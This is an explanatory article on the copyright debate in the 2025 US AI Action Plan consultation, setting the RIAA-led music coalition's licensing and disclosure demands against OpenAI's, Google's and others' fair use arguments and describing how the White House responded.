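# The RIAA's Opposition to AI Fair Use Claims in the 2025 US AI Action Plan Consultation

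## The 2025 consultation and the fair use claims of AI developers

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what a national plan for artificial intelligence should contain, and copyright became one of the most disputed subjects in the replies. OpenAI, Google and other developers wanted the government to protect training, which adjusts an AI model using large amounts of data and involves copying the works in that data. They argued that US law already permits this copying as fair use, a legal defence for some copying without the owner's permission. A coalition of ten music organisations, led by the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), opposed them and asked the government to support licensing.

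The RIAA is the trade association for US record companies, including the three largest, Universal, Sony and Warner. Since June 2024, labels in those three groups had been suing Suno and Udio, two companies whose software generates songs from written prompts, alleging that both had copied their recordings for training.

### The request for information

The consultation stems from Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. The order revoked earlier AI policies and gave senior advisers 180 days to submit an action plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), issued on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, followed on 6 February, with comments due by 15 March.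 Among the main filings, OpenAI and Google dated theirs 13 March, and the music coalition followed a day later.

Each respondent could send one submission of up to 15 pages, preferably with concrete policy actions. The notice had no question about training or fair use, but "intellectual property" was listed as one of some twenty possible topics.

The law firm Mintz (2025) reported an early count of 8,755 comments on 21 March. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, gives a final count of 10,068 on its official page, *Comments Received in Response to* the request, after removing duplicates and submissions that did not answer the notice. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributed about 755 of these to organisations and academics. More than 9,000 came from individuals, nearly all of whom raised the risk of copyright infringement in AI training. The developers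 were therefore arguing against most of the comments, though the comments are a poor measure of public opinion because commenters select themselves.

### Fair use, applied to a song

The defence stands in section 107 of the Copyright Act. Under the official text at govinfo, fair use of a work "for purposes such as criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching", scholarship or research does not infringe copyright. AI training is not among the examples, but the examples do not close the list. Judges decide case by case, and they must consider at least four factors, which the University of Rochester library gives in short form. Suppose a company copies a hit ballad, along with millions of other recordings, to train a music generator:

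1. *The purpose and character of the use.* The company will say that it copied the ballad to extract statistical patterns, which is a new or "transformative" purpose. The label will answer that the purpose is commercial and that the product is more music.
2. *The nature of the copyrighted work.* A song is creative expression, not a table of facts, and this helps the label.
3. *The amount and substantiality of the portion used.* The company took the whole recording. It can reply that training requires whole recordings and that no listener ever hears the copy.
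4. *The effect on the potential market for the original, or on its value.* The label may point to sales lost to generated songs, and to the licence fee that the company never paid. Which of these losses count is one of the main points in dispute.

No single factor settles a case, so a defendant can do badly on the second and third and still win. By March 2025 very few courts had ruled on how the factors apply to AI training, although a federal court had rejected the fair use defence a month earlier in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a dispute over a legal research tool.

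### What a policy plan can do about copyright

The White House could not have settled the fair use question in its plan. Only Congress can amend the Copyright Act, and judges follow the statute and earlier rulings. Private owners enforce their copyrights by suing, so a president could not end the suits by instructing federal prosecutors to drop them. Trump's order requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law" and creates no right enforceable against the government. The IAPP called the eventual plan "an advisory document without force of law".

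Some supporters of the developers said so at the time. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, has long defended fair use for computational research. In his submission to the consultation, *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Sag (2025) urged the government to act if the courts ruled against training, but he thought it could do so only through legislation, not agency rulemaking or executive action. Lawyers at Baker Botts later made a similar point about a White House policy framework, writing that an official belief that training is lawful gives developers "a degree of political cover" but does not change their legal position.

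The executive branch can also state a view, in the hope that judges and legislators will take notice. The Justice Department can file a statement of interest, which gives the government's position in a lawsuit it is not a party to. The White House can send Congress a bill or oppose one, and its trade negotiators can press other countries over their copyright rules. Rights owners had as much reason as developers to want such help. According to the music trade publication Complete Music Update (2025), they would have preferred governments to state that AI companies always need licences, which would have spared rights owners years of litigation.

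### OpenAI and the "freedom to learn"

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used all 15 pages allowed and spent about a page and a half on copyright, under the heading "Promoting the Freedom to Learn" (OpenAI, 2025). In the filing, this phrase covers both Americans' freedom to learn from AI and AI models' ability to "learn" from copyrighted material, and OpenAI asked the government to preserve both.

OpenAI argued that training is fair use because it transforms existing works. It said its models are trained to extract patterns, linguistic structures and "contextual insights", not to replicate works for the public to consume. It concluded that training uses existing works to make something "wholly new and different without eroding the commercial value of those existing works". The argument relies on the first and fourth statutory factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. The claim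 about purpose has respectable support in cases where courts allowed the copying of entire works for search and analysis. OpenAI offered no figures for the claim about commercial value. That claim also assumes that harm comes from reproduction, so it does not address the harm to a songwriter who loses work to a stream of new, non-infringing songs.

OpenAI credited fair use with much of America's lead in AI start-ups, investment and research. It compared this with the European Union's text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works for computer analysis without a licence unless rights holders opt out. Britain was then considering a similar rule. OpenAI objected that opt-outs make the supply of data unpredictable, and that this hurts small entrants with limited budgets the most.

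OpenAI's warning about China drew the most attention of any passage in its filing. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had recently released a reasoning model called R1. OpenAI rated R1 as at best on par with several American models but took it as a sign that the American lead was narrowing. It predicted that Chinese developers would have unfettered access to data, including copyrighted data, and warned that if American companies were "left without fair use access, the race for AI is effectively over". Elsewhere in the filing, OpenAI called this "copyright arbitrage". It argued that China is unlikely to respect other countries' copyright when training its systems and probably has the same data already, so a restrictive rule would handicap American laboratories while giving authors and musicians little protection.

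This last step answers the objection that creators deserve protection whatever China does, but it proves less than OpenAI needed. A songwriter whose work a Chinese company copies without payment is still better off if an American company pays for it. The warning also compares unlimited access for Chinese companies with no fair use for American ones, and leaves out the possibility that American companies pay for what they use. *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column in the newsletter Platformer, was open to the fair use argument in some cases but called it "absurd" to suggest that paying for licences would immediately lose America the race. Its author disclosed that his partner worked at the AI company Anthropic.

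OpenAI's two descriptions of American law are also in tension. The copyright section presents fair use as the foundation of American success, while the passage on arbitrage lists the United States among the countries "that do not clearly protect AI training by statute". Both can be true, since a flexible doctrine may help an industry grow and still leave it exposed to lawsuits, such as the one the *New York Times* had brought against OpenAI. But in the second description, OpenAI admits that the law was not settled.

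What OpenAI asked for was milder than the rhetoric around it. It proposed that the government:

- shape international discussions of copyright and AI, and work to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American firms;
- assess how much data American AI firms have available, and whether other countries are restricting their access to it;
- encourage more access to data that the government holds or supports, which would matter most "if shifting copyright rules restrict American companies' access to training data";
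- monitor domestic policy debates and ongoing litigation, and weigh in where "pro-innovation principles are at risk".

The executive branch has the power to do all four. The third is partly a hedge against losing in court. The fourth would involve the government most directly in litigation, since "weighing in" would in practice mean filing briefs in cases like OpenAI's own.

### Google and "publicly available" material

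Google's 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) covered copyright in one three-sentence paragraph, alongside paragraphs on privacy and patents. Google described "balanced copyright rules, such as fair use and text-and-data mining exceptions" as critical to AI systems' ability to learn from earlier knowledge. It wrote that such rules let developers train on "copyrighted, publicly available material" without significantly affecting rights holders, and spare developers "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations with data holders". Google gave the example of scientific papers, which researchers want to search by machine for new hypotheses.

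"Publicly available" material can still be under copyright. A record company's official video on a free website is available to anyone with a browser, but the company still owns the recording. Google did not define the term or say whether it covers material that an owner has put online with a notice forbidding AI training.

The complaint about negotiations is the most practical part of Google's case. A developer that needs permission must find each owner, agree on a price and wait, and must do this repeatedly if it needs millions of works. The burden is heavier when ownership is spread among more people and companies. It is plainly enormous for web pages but lighter for recorded music, because a few companies hold much of the commercial catalogue. Google's example of scientific papers does not show which of these situations is more typical.

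Google made no specific copyright request in the paragraph. It recommended more generally that federal policy "preserve access to data for fair learning", and repeated that phrase in its public summary of the filing, which does not use the word "copyright". Two other recommendations relate indirectly to copyright. Google wanted the government to oppose disclosure rules that would force developers to reveal trade secrets, and to resist foreign restrictions on AI development.

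### Was it an "exemption"?

OpenAI and Google both held that copyright law, properly read, already allowed training, and they wanted the government to defend that reading. Neither company asked in its own filing for an exemption, which would release it from a rule that otherwise applied. Some of the press nonetheless described their position as a plea for special treatment. Engadget ran the headline *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption*, and TechSpot wrote that the plan could classify training as fair use and so give AI companies unrestricted access to data.

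Other filings went further. According to Platformer, Meta called on Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reported the same request. Such an order would not have bound the courts.

OpenAI and Google also filed jointly through AI Progress (2025), a lobbying coalition whose other members included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Midjourney and Microsoft. Its six-page submission of 14 March, nearly all of it about copyright, urged policymakers to preserve the flexibility of the law and to affirm that it is "a protected fair use to train on publicly available works". The claim that the two companies wanted an official declaration is therefore true of this joint filing but not of their individual ones.

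AI Progress made the fullest legal argument of the developers' filings, relying on four decisions in which courts found fair use. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a company copied game code to learn how to write compatible games. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) and *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the defendants scanned millions of books to make them searchable. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), Google reused parts of a programming interface for a new platform. AI Progress argued that training is similar because developers copy works to derive patterns and relationships from them, and the models do not rely on the protected expression. The two book cases strongly support the copying but are weaker on market harm. A search index does not replace a novel, whereas a generated song may well replace a recorded one. *Sega* is closer on this point because Accolade's games competed with Sega's.

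AI Progress also opposed statutory licensing, in which the law grants the licence and public authorities set the terms. It wrote that existing schemes may cover millions of works, but one for AI training would have to pay royalties on billions, many of them anonymous or unclaimed. The music coalition also opposed government-set rates, but the two sides disagreed on disclosure. AI Progress wanted to bar governments from forcing companies to reveal their datasets, arguing that this would give confidential information to foreign competitors. Without some disclosure, however, rights holders may have no way to find out that a developer has copied their work.

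### Libraries, authors and a law professor

Some groups that do not sell AI models also supported the developers' reading of the law. The Library Copyright Alliance's *LCA Comments on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued, on behalf of the main American library associations, that courts should treat the ingestion of content for many AI activities as fair use, and that licence terms that take away fair use rights should not be enforced. Such terms affect libraries directly, because they buy access to databases under contracts that may forbid computer analysis.

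The Authors Alliance (2025), a non-profit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, many of them academics, was confident that American courts would find AI training to be fair use. It worried about how long this would take, because *Google v. Oracle* had lasted more than ten years, and small companies and university researchers cannot bear that risk as OpenAI can. Its requests were the most far-reaching of those in support of fair use. It asked the administration to make its backing clear, possibly by intervening in the lawsuits, and to encourage Congress to add AI training to section 107 as an example of fair use and create separate safe harbours. The group also set a limit that OpenAI and Google had not spelled out, noting that not every use by an AI company is fair and that a tool that lets people reproduce entire works verbatim "may be a step too far".

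Sag's submission supplied the theory behind much of this. He called training a "nonexpressive" use because the developer copies works but does not pass their expression on to any reader or listener. He also made a version of the competition argument that does not depend on China. Trained models are easy to move, so if American courts forbade unlicensed training, companies could train in Japan, Singapore or Israel and serve American customers from there. They could also bring the finished model back to the United States, because in Sag's view it is neither a copy of the training data nor a derivative work. That view holds only to the extent that models do not retain the works, and Sag himself wrote only that they "by-and-large" do not.

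Sag argued that licensing at the scale of the largest language models is "a fantasy". Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At a generous estimate, the print edition of the *New York Times* yields 1.82 million tokens a week, so it would take about 158,500 years to produce that many. Sag accepted that developers will pay for high-quality material that they cannot otherwise reach. He gave no similar calculation for music, where a developer needs far fewer works and can get many of them from the companies that the RIAA represents.

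## What the RIAA and other creative groups argued

The music coalition made its case in the RIAA's *Comments on the Request for Information* (2025), a joint submission dated 14 March that an RIAA lawyer signed on behalf of ten organisations. The RIAA, the American Association of Independent Music and the National Music Publishers' Association represent businesses that own recordings or songs. The American Federation of Musicians, the Nashville Songwriters Association International, the Artist Rights Alliance and the Recording Academy represent people who make music. The rest are labour organisations that extend well beyond music: the actors' and broadcasters' union SAG-AFTRA, the stage and film crews' union IATSE, and the Department for Professional Employees, a group of 24 unions within the AFL-CIO.

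Some of these groups negotiate against each other over pay. The groups agreed that AI developers should need permission, but did not say how labels, publishers and performers would divide the proceeds. The coalition did not mention OpenAI's or Google's filing, but it addressed the argument about American competitiveness, writing that AI progress and strong copyright protection "are not mutually exclusive".

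### The economic case

The coalition began by saying that the copyright industries contributed more than $3.3 trillion to US GDP, or 12.31 per cent of the economy, and employed over 21 million workers. The figures come from a study that two economists prepared for the International Intellectual Property Alliance, a group of copyright trade associations that includes the RIAA.

The total depends on a broad definition. The Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for rights owners in many fields, used the same study's count of "core" copyright industries in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action*. That count is just over $2 trillion, or 7.66 per cent. Music is a small part of either number. Music Creators North America (2025), an alliance of songwriters' and composers' groups that filed separately, put music's contribution at over $200 billion a year.

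None of these figures measures what unlicensed training costs anyone. According to the coalition's own source, the core industries grew almost three times as fast as the US economy from 2020 to 2023. This growth shows how much the industries could lose, but it is not evidence that AI had already harmed them.

### Licences before deployment

The coalition first asked that the plan "demand" licences. Before deploying an AI system, a developer would need a licence for any copyrighted works used to train it, and authorisation for any use of a person's name, image, likeness or voice in the training. Owners and developers would negotiate the terms privately, "without regulation". This free market licensing would exclude government-set rates, which already apply to some uses of music, such as recording a cover version.

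To show that licensing is practical, the coalition listed deals developers had already signed. OpenAI had licences from Shutterstock, the *Financial Times*, the Associated Press, the *Guardian*, News Corp and others, and Microsoft, Google and Perplexity had also paid for material. The coalition also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that "creators deserve control over how their creations are used" and should get "significant upside benefit". Altman's words are weaker evidence than the deals, because a developer could offer creators opt-outs or a share of its revenue without accepting that training requires a licence.

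The deals show that developers will pay for some material, but most of those listed are with news publishers, academic publishers and picture agencies. The only music company the coalition named was Symphonic, a distributor that opened its catalogue to licensed training in 2024. The News/Media Alliance's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) gave a total of more than 100 publicly reported deals, but these cover various uses of AI, including "grounding", in which a model draws on a publisher's text while answering a question. A deal with one owner also does not mean that a developer has licensed everything else it uses. The coalition acknowledged in a footnote that rights owners had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training on unlicensed works.

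Ownership of music catalogues is concentrated among a few companies, which makes licensing easier. But a recorded song normally has two copyrights, one in the recording and one in the composition, and several writers with different publishers may share the composition copyright. The coalition endorsed the principle that developers need authorisation "from all rights holders". Under that principle, a single co-writer's publisher could keep a song out of a training set even if every other rights holder agreed.

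The coalition also argued that licensing would make AI better. It wrote that training on synthetic content, meaning material that AI has generated, "destroys the AI" and results in "model collapse". Model collapse does occur when developers train each new model on the output of the last, because rare features of the original data disappear and quality falls. But this does not show that any use of synthetic content ruins a model. In a press release a few days later, RIAA chairman Mitch Glazier condemned distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, as a way "to create competing models" (RIAA, 2025), which implies that models trained on synthetic content can be good enough to compete.

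Glazier's comparison was more effective as a moral argument. He equated distillation with "ripping off creators through unlicensed copying", and OpenAI had itself suggested that DeepSeek may have distilled its models. A company that objects to distillation will find it harder to defend unlicensed copying, even though the legal claims differ.

The coalition suggested that licensing could give American developers an advantage over foreign rivals. Their funding and relationships put them in a better position to license high-quality American works, while foreign rivals might have to settle for worse material. This argument applies to competitors that respect copyright, but it does not address OpenAI's warning about Chinese developers who copy without permission. The coalition itself described "sophisticated foreign actors" as a primary driver of copyright theft.

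### Fair use as "manageable and nuanced"

The coalition wanted to keep the existing fair use doctrine, which it described as a "manageable and nuanced approach" to unauthorised copying for AI training. It asked that the plan support existing copyright law and reject new regulations or exceptions. OpenAI and Google also wanted to keep the doctrine, but they disagreed with the coalition over how it applies to training.

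The coalition relied on *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the February ruling over a legal research tool. In one passage it wrote that the court had "confirmed that licensing is required in order to use copyrighted content" for training. In another, it said only that the court had rejected the defence for "the type of AI training at issue in that case". Only the second statement is accurate. The ruling came from a single trial court and does not bind other judges, and the Copyright Alliance counted nearly forty federal lawsuits over AI training still in progress. The coalition predicted that those would end "on similar grounds". The News/Media Alliance read the case more narrowly, as a ruling about training used to create directly competitive products.

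The coalition's request that judges decide fair use case by case weakens its request for licences, because judges may find that some training needs no licence. A plan that required licences for "any copyrighted works" would decide those cases against the developers in advance. The two requests are consistent only if fair use never covers unlicensed AI training, and one ruling cannot establish that.

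The licensing deals also matter legally because they bear on market harm, the fourth fair use factor. The coalition stressed the *Ross* court's finding that a potential market for training material existed. The News/Media Alliance wrote openly that developing such markets helps owners enforce their rights. Developers can object that this is circular, since an unpaid fee is a loss only if the law required payment. Signed deals weaken the objection by showing that buyers exist, but they do not remove it, because a company may pay to avoid a lawsuit or to get cleaner data.

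A footnote qualifies the claim that existing law is sufficient. It refers to earlier comments in which the RIAA and the independent labels' association told the Copyright Office that Congress might need to consider a new exclusive right, depending on how AI systems come to ingest works. The right would be added to those in section 106 of the Copyright Act, such as the rights to reproduce and distribute a work, and would let owners control the ingestion of their works into AI models. The two groups were probably concerned that a future training method might not make a "copy" in the legal sense. The coalition did not ask for this right in 2025.

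### Exceptions abroad

The coalition wanted the United States to oppose any foreign text and data mining exception that covers copyrighted works, and to call for the repeal of those already in force. It named Japan, Singapore and the European Union as having some form of exception. It argued that most such laws predate commercial generative AI and that nearly every country that has considered one since has decided against it, though it gave no source for the second claim. It also cited a precedent from the first Trump administration, which had rejected proposals to include such exceptions in the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada.

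The coalition also wrote that fair use is unique to American law and "cannot and should not be exported". Other countries would then have neither the American defence nor an exception of their own. If American courts later found that AI training is fair use, US negotiators would be pressing other governments to forbid something US law allowed.

Both sides worried that AI companies would move abroad. Matthew Sag had argued that American courts should permit training because developers could otherwise train in Japan or Singapore. The coalition argued instead that the US government should get those countries to close their copyright exceptions. This remedy depends on foreign legislatures, and the White House has much less influence over them than over its own policy.

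Rights owners and OpenAI also both disliked opt-outs. OpenAI objected that they reduce the supply of data, whereas the Copyright Alliance objected that they fail to protect owners. The Alliance gave the example of a song that may be on a streaming service, in the background of a user's video and in an advertisement, with its lyrics on another website. The owner cannot attach an opt-out signal to every copy. A common signal, the robots.txt file, tells automated crawlers which parts of a website to avoid, but it applies to a web address rather than a work, crawlers can ignore it, and it may also remove the page from search results. These are strong practical objections to opt-outs as they stood, and they would apply even if every developer acted in good faith.

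### Records and the TRAIN Act

The coalition wanted the plan to "require" developers to keep adequate records of their training material and where it came from. Developers would also publish summaries detailed enough for copyright owners to tell whether a developer had used their works without a licence. An owner who believed in good faith that this had happened could get more information. For a large music catalogue, such a summary would be close to a full list of titles.

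To support its request for mandatory disclosure, the coalition cited a survey in which only 35 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies. But the remedies it quoted from the survey were better understanding of the technology, thorough testing and consideration for people whom AI might harm, none of which concerns copyright. A better reason for disclosure is that owners cannot negotiate a licence, or sue, without knowing that a developer has used their work. This also explains how the coalition could ask for both mandatory disclosure and licences "without regulation", since it wanted the government to stay out of prices but make sure that sellers had information.

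Its preferred tool was the TRAIN Act, a bill that Senator Peter Welch of Vermont had introduced in November 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2024) would create a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, that a copyright owner could obtain without first filing a lawsuit. Senator Peter Welch's *TRAIN Act Sen Peter Welch Background* (2024) compares it to the process already used against internet piracy. Suppose a songwriter suspects that a music generator has trained on one of her ballads:

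1. She swears that she believes in good faith that the developer used the ballad, and that she wants the records only to find out and to protect her rights.
2. She asks a federal district court for a subpoena. It covers copies of her works in the training data, or records "sufficient to identify with certainty" which of them the developer used.
3. The developer must "expeditiously disclose" the material, in the words that JD Supra's *TRAIN Act targets transparency in generative AI training practices* quotes from the bill. It need not reveal anything about other people's works.
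4. If the developer does not comply, a court may presume that it copied the ballad. The presumption is "rebuttable", which means that the developer can still defeat it with evidence that no copying took place.

The coalition emphasised that the bill has no fines. According to Mondaq's *New House Bill on AI Transparency Aims to Pull Back the Curtain*, a later House version lets courts penalise copyright owners who request subpoenas in bad faith.

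The presumption covers only copying, so a developer who ignored the subpoena could still argue fair use. A company that already admits to training on large amounts of copyrighted music would lose little by staying silent. The bill would be most useful against developers who say nothing about their data. The threshold is low because the songwriter's belief only needs to be sincere. A label could ask about every recording it owns and might learn a lot about a dataset that way. Developers had asked the government to prevent this kind of forced disclosure.

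### Labels, voices and human authorship

The coalition asked for the plan to support labels on material generated by AI alone, and pointed out that several companies already used watermarks or similar signals. The Digital Media Licensing Association, a trade body for picture agencies and other licensors, went further, arguing in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action* that voluntary schemes would not produce a common standard without regulation. It wanted labels to identify the model that had made or altered a file, and registries that could restore removed labels.

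Copyright protects a recording but not the singer's voice, so a voice clone can do harm even when the song is new. The coalition described the NO FAKES Act, which addresses this problem, as a national minimum of protection for voice and likeness against unauthorised digital replicas, with remedies for victims and exceptions for free speech. It widened the bill's appeal beyond musicians by mentioning clones of President Trump and Vice President Vance, and scams that imitate a relative's voice. It also argued that the bill would benefit developers, who would otherwise face inconsistent state laws.

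Finally, the coalition wanted copyright to protect only human expression. It relied on a January 2025 Copyright Office report, which found that purely AI-generated material does not qualify, although a person's selection and arrangement of such material may. This was its best-supported legal claim, but the coalition overstated the constitutional argument by writing that the Constitution "only protects the rights of human beings". Companies have constitutional rights too, and record companies own many of the copyrights at issue. The rule also helps the coalition's members commercially. If nobody owns a fully generated song, its maker cannot stop others from copying it, which makes it worth less as an investment, although anyone can still release such songs in large numbers.

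### What other creative groups asked for

The Copyright Alliance came closest to asking the White House to do nothing. It wanted a "no touch" approach to copyright and licensing, with fair use left to the courts, and quoted OpenAI and Google in support. In comments to the Copyright Office in 2023, OpenAI had called legislative changes "premature", and Google had written that the courts were the right place to start. The Alliance's one exception was for disclosure rules covering only works that developers had used without a licence. This position is more consistent than the music coalition's, since it leaves the courts to decide when a licence is needed. The Digital Media Licensing Association repeated much of the Alliance's text word for word, so the two submissions are not independent.

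Book publishers concentrated on piracy. The Association of American Publishers asked the White House to reject "a bloated fair use defense" and to denounce the use of pirate sites to build training datasets, which it called "clearly illegal". *AAP Submits AI Recommendations to White House* (Hershberger, 2025) reports that the association also wanted law enforcement against the sites, and action by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission under their powers over unfair competition. The piracy argument concerns how a developer obtained a book rather than what it does with it, so a court could accept training as a fair purpose and still object to a pirated source. The association's president, Maria Pallante, was cautiously optimistic about the politics. Publishers Weekly quoted her as saying that the first Trump administration had been "generally pretty good" on intellectual property,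 but that the tech sector now "literally lives in D.C."

The News/Media Alliance, which represents over 2,200 publishers, argued partly on competition grounds. It complained that dominant companies tie AI features to their search engines, so a publisher who refuses the AI use risks disappearing from search results. OpenAI had warned that restricting access to data would hurt small entrants most. The Alliance replied in effect that small entrants suffer more from large rivals who take data on terms nobody else can get. It said smaller AI companies were often the ones exploring licences, including revenue-sharing deals. It named Perplexity and ProRata among the AI companies with licences, but gave no figures to show that such deals could support a leading model.

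The sharpest departure came from songwriters. The Music Creators North America submission, which the Songwriters Guild of America and the Society of Composers & Lyricists joined, asked for new legislation where the RIAA's coalition had defended the existing law. It proposed:

- a separate new right for music creators to control the use of their works in generative AI;
- a "heavy presumption" against fair use when developers use music without permission;
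- royalties both on the works a system ingests and on the gross revenue from its output;
- collective bargaining over the rates.

The new right would belong at first only to the human creators, even for songs written as works for hire, which normally belong to the employer. A creator could transfer it only by signing a new document after the law took effect, so publishers could not rely on old contracts to license these songs for AI. The proposal would therefore protect songwriters from their business partners as well as from developers. It also reflects songwriters' weaker bargaining position, since an individual has little to offer a developer alone, while a company with a large catalogue can do well in private negotiations.

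The songwriters, unlike the coalition, also cited an estimate of harm. A study for CISAC, the international body of authors' societies, projected that AI-generated music would displace $16 billion in royalties by 2028. The estimate addresses competition from new songs that copy no particular work, a harm OpenAI's argument had left out. But the forecast comes from an interested party, and it does not separate the effect of unlicensed training from the effect of AI music in general, which could displace human work even if generators were trained entirely on licensed songs.

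### The Hollywood letter

The best-known response came from more than 400 actors, directors, musicians and executives, including Paul McCartney, Cate Blanchett and Ben Stiller. According to MediaPost's *Hollywood Responds To Google, OpenAI Challenges To Copyright Laws*, Natasha Lyonne and Bryn Mooser, founders of the studio Asteria Film, led the effort to circulate it. TheWrap's *Ben Stiller, Aubrey Plaza Among More Than 400 Stars Who Urge Trump* reported that the organisers submitted it shortly before the midnight deadline on 15 March and kept collecting signatures afterwards.

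In their letter, which *More than 400 artists send letter to Trump* (Mouriquand, 2025) reproduces in full, the signatories asked that the plan uphold existing copyright law. They said that the arts and entertainment industry supports 2.3 million American jobs, and that developers could get what they needed by negotiating licences "just as every other industry does". Unlike the music coalition, they named their opponents, accusing Google and OpenAI of "arguing for a special government exemption" so that the companies could "freely exploit" creative work. A covering note to potential signatories went further, stating that the two companies had recommended that the government "remove all legal protections" around copyright for AI training.

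Neither company had asked for that, or for an exemption. In its filing, OpenAI proposed a copyright strategy that would also protect "the rights and interests of content creators" (Lehane, 2025). Google used the word "exceptions" to refer to existing fair use and text and data mining rules. The letter also accused AI companies of demanding "unfettered access to all data and information". OpenAI had used the words "unfettered access", but about Chinese developers.

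The signatories were right that if the developers' reading of fair use prevailed, developers could train on a great deal of creative work without asking or paying. This would be an exemption only if the law already required licensing, which the signatories treated as settled when their letter described licensing as "what the law requires". They also claimed to defend "all writers" and scientists, although the Authors Alliance, whose members include many academics, had asked the administration to support fair use. Some of the trade press adopted the signatories' account. Music Business Worldwide's *What the RIAA, NMPA and other music organizations want* (2025) reported that OpenAI had called for "fundamental changes to US copyright law", although OpenAI had asked the government to preserve the doctrine it was relying on in court.

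## How the White House has answered

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, does not contain the words "copyright" or "fair use", although most commenters had raised the issue. "Intellectual property" appears once, in a passage on protecting AI innovations, where the White House wrote that the government must address "security risks to American AI companies, talent, intellectual property, and systems". It recommended that defence, intelligence and other agencies help AI developers protect themselves against hackers and insiders, so the term refers mainly to the developers' own property.

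On related subjects, the plan mostly favoured the developers. OpenAI had asked for more access to government data, and the White House proposed an online portal and secure computing facilities for AI work on restricted federal datasets. Book publishers had wanted the Federal Trade Commission to treat the use of pirated books as unfair competition. The White House instead recommended reviewing the commission's Biden-era investigations to ensure none relied on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

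### Explanations for the silence

Trump officials' only explanation for the plan's lack of a copyright section is that the courts should decide what AI companies owe copyright owners. They told Politico this, according to Complete Music Update's *Getting AI companies to agree to licensing deals with copyright owners* (2025). Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025) describes the same comment as an attempt to clarify a speech Trump gave later that day.

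The International Center for Law & Economics' *The White House's AI Action Plan* suggested that the omission "may reflect limits on executive authority", but called it conspicuous because developers still faced unpredictable liability. A commentator at AEI, a Washington think tank, found the omission odd and thought the executive branch could have issued guidance on the boundaries of fair use. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* called it a "surprising snub to the AI industry". Complete Music Update raised the possibility that officials expected the courts to side with developers, who had just won the first two fair use rulings on generative AI.

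The plan contained no binding rule on training because the White House has limited authority. The White House could still have given an opinion, as it did eight months later without any new powers.

### Trump's speech

Trump took a side within hours. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025) records that he spoke at 5:21 p.m. in a Washington auditorium. The All-In podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum hosted the event, and the chief executives of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD attended, according to Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025).

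In *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*, a transcript from the Institute for Policy Innovation, Trump said that no AI programme could succeed if it had to pay for "every single article, book or anything else that you've read". He said he appreciated the concern, but "you just can't do it because it's not doable". He compared training to a person gaining knowledge from a book without breaking copyright law, and added that "China's not doing it". But he also said, "Of course, you can't copy or plagiarize an article."

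The comparison with reading leaves out copying, which the lawsuits are about. A person can read a book without copying it, but a developer has to copy a work to train on it. Trump also exaggerated the burden of licensing when he described thousands of contract negotiations "for every time we use AI". A developer would negotiate a training licence before building a model, not each time someone used it.

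The remarks, which Publishers Weekly thought were unscripted, had no legal effect. Trump signed three executive orders at the event, on AI infrastructure, technology exports and ideological bias in the AI the government buys, but none dealt with copyright.

### How creative groups reacted

Some rights owners welcomed the plan. The Association of American Publishers responded before the speech, and its president, Maria Pallante, thanked the administration for its leadership and for consulting interested groups. Publishers Weekly reported that the association stressed that the plan did not weaken copyright, although some technology companies had wanted it to. Within the music coalition, the Recording Academy called the omission "a small yet meaningful victory" for creators, but noted that Trump had questioned whether paying for training material was practical. Takahashi wrote in *Trump's AI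 Action Plan reactions* that Hollywood companies, however, were unhappy to see no new protection for the works that AI models ingest.

The coalition's main requests fared as follows:

| The coalition's request | The AI Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Licences for training, at privately negotiated prices | Nothing |
| Support for existing copyright law and no new exceptions | No statement of support, and no new exception |
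| Opposition to text and data mining exceptions abroad | Nothing specific; diplomats should promote AI governance that favours innovation |
| Records and public summaries of training material | Disclosure only by federally funded researchers, and only of "non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets" |
| Labels on AI-generated material | No labels; a possible voluntary benchmark for detecting deepfakes in legal evidence |
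| The TRAIN Act | Nothing |
| The NO FAKES Act | Nothing; the plan cites the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against sexually explicit deepfakes |

The coalition therefore got almost nothing that required the government to act. But the government also did not issue the official declaration on fair use that Meta and AI Progress had asked for, so the record companies could continue their lawsuits against Suno and Udio without a formal government position against them.

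The instruction to diplomats may even hurt the coalition, because a trade negotiator told to promote innovation could reasonably support another country's copyright exception for text and data mining.

### The March 2026 framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress dated 20 March, states the administration's belief that training AI on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". It acknowledges that "arguments to the contrary exist" and therefore supports letting the courts resolve the issue. It also asks Congress not to take any action that would affect how judges decide whether training is fair use.

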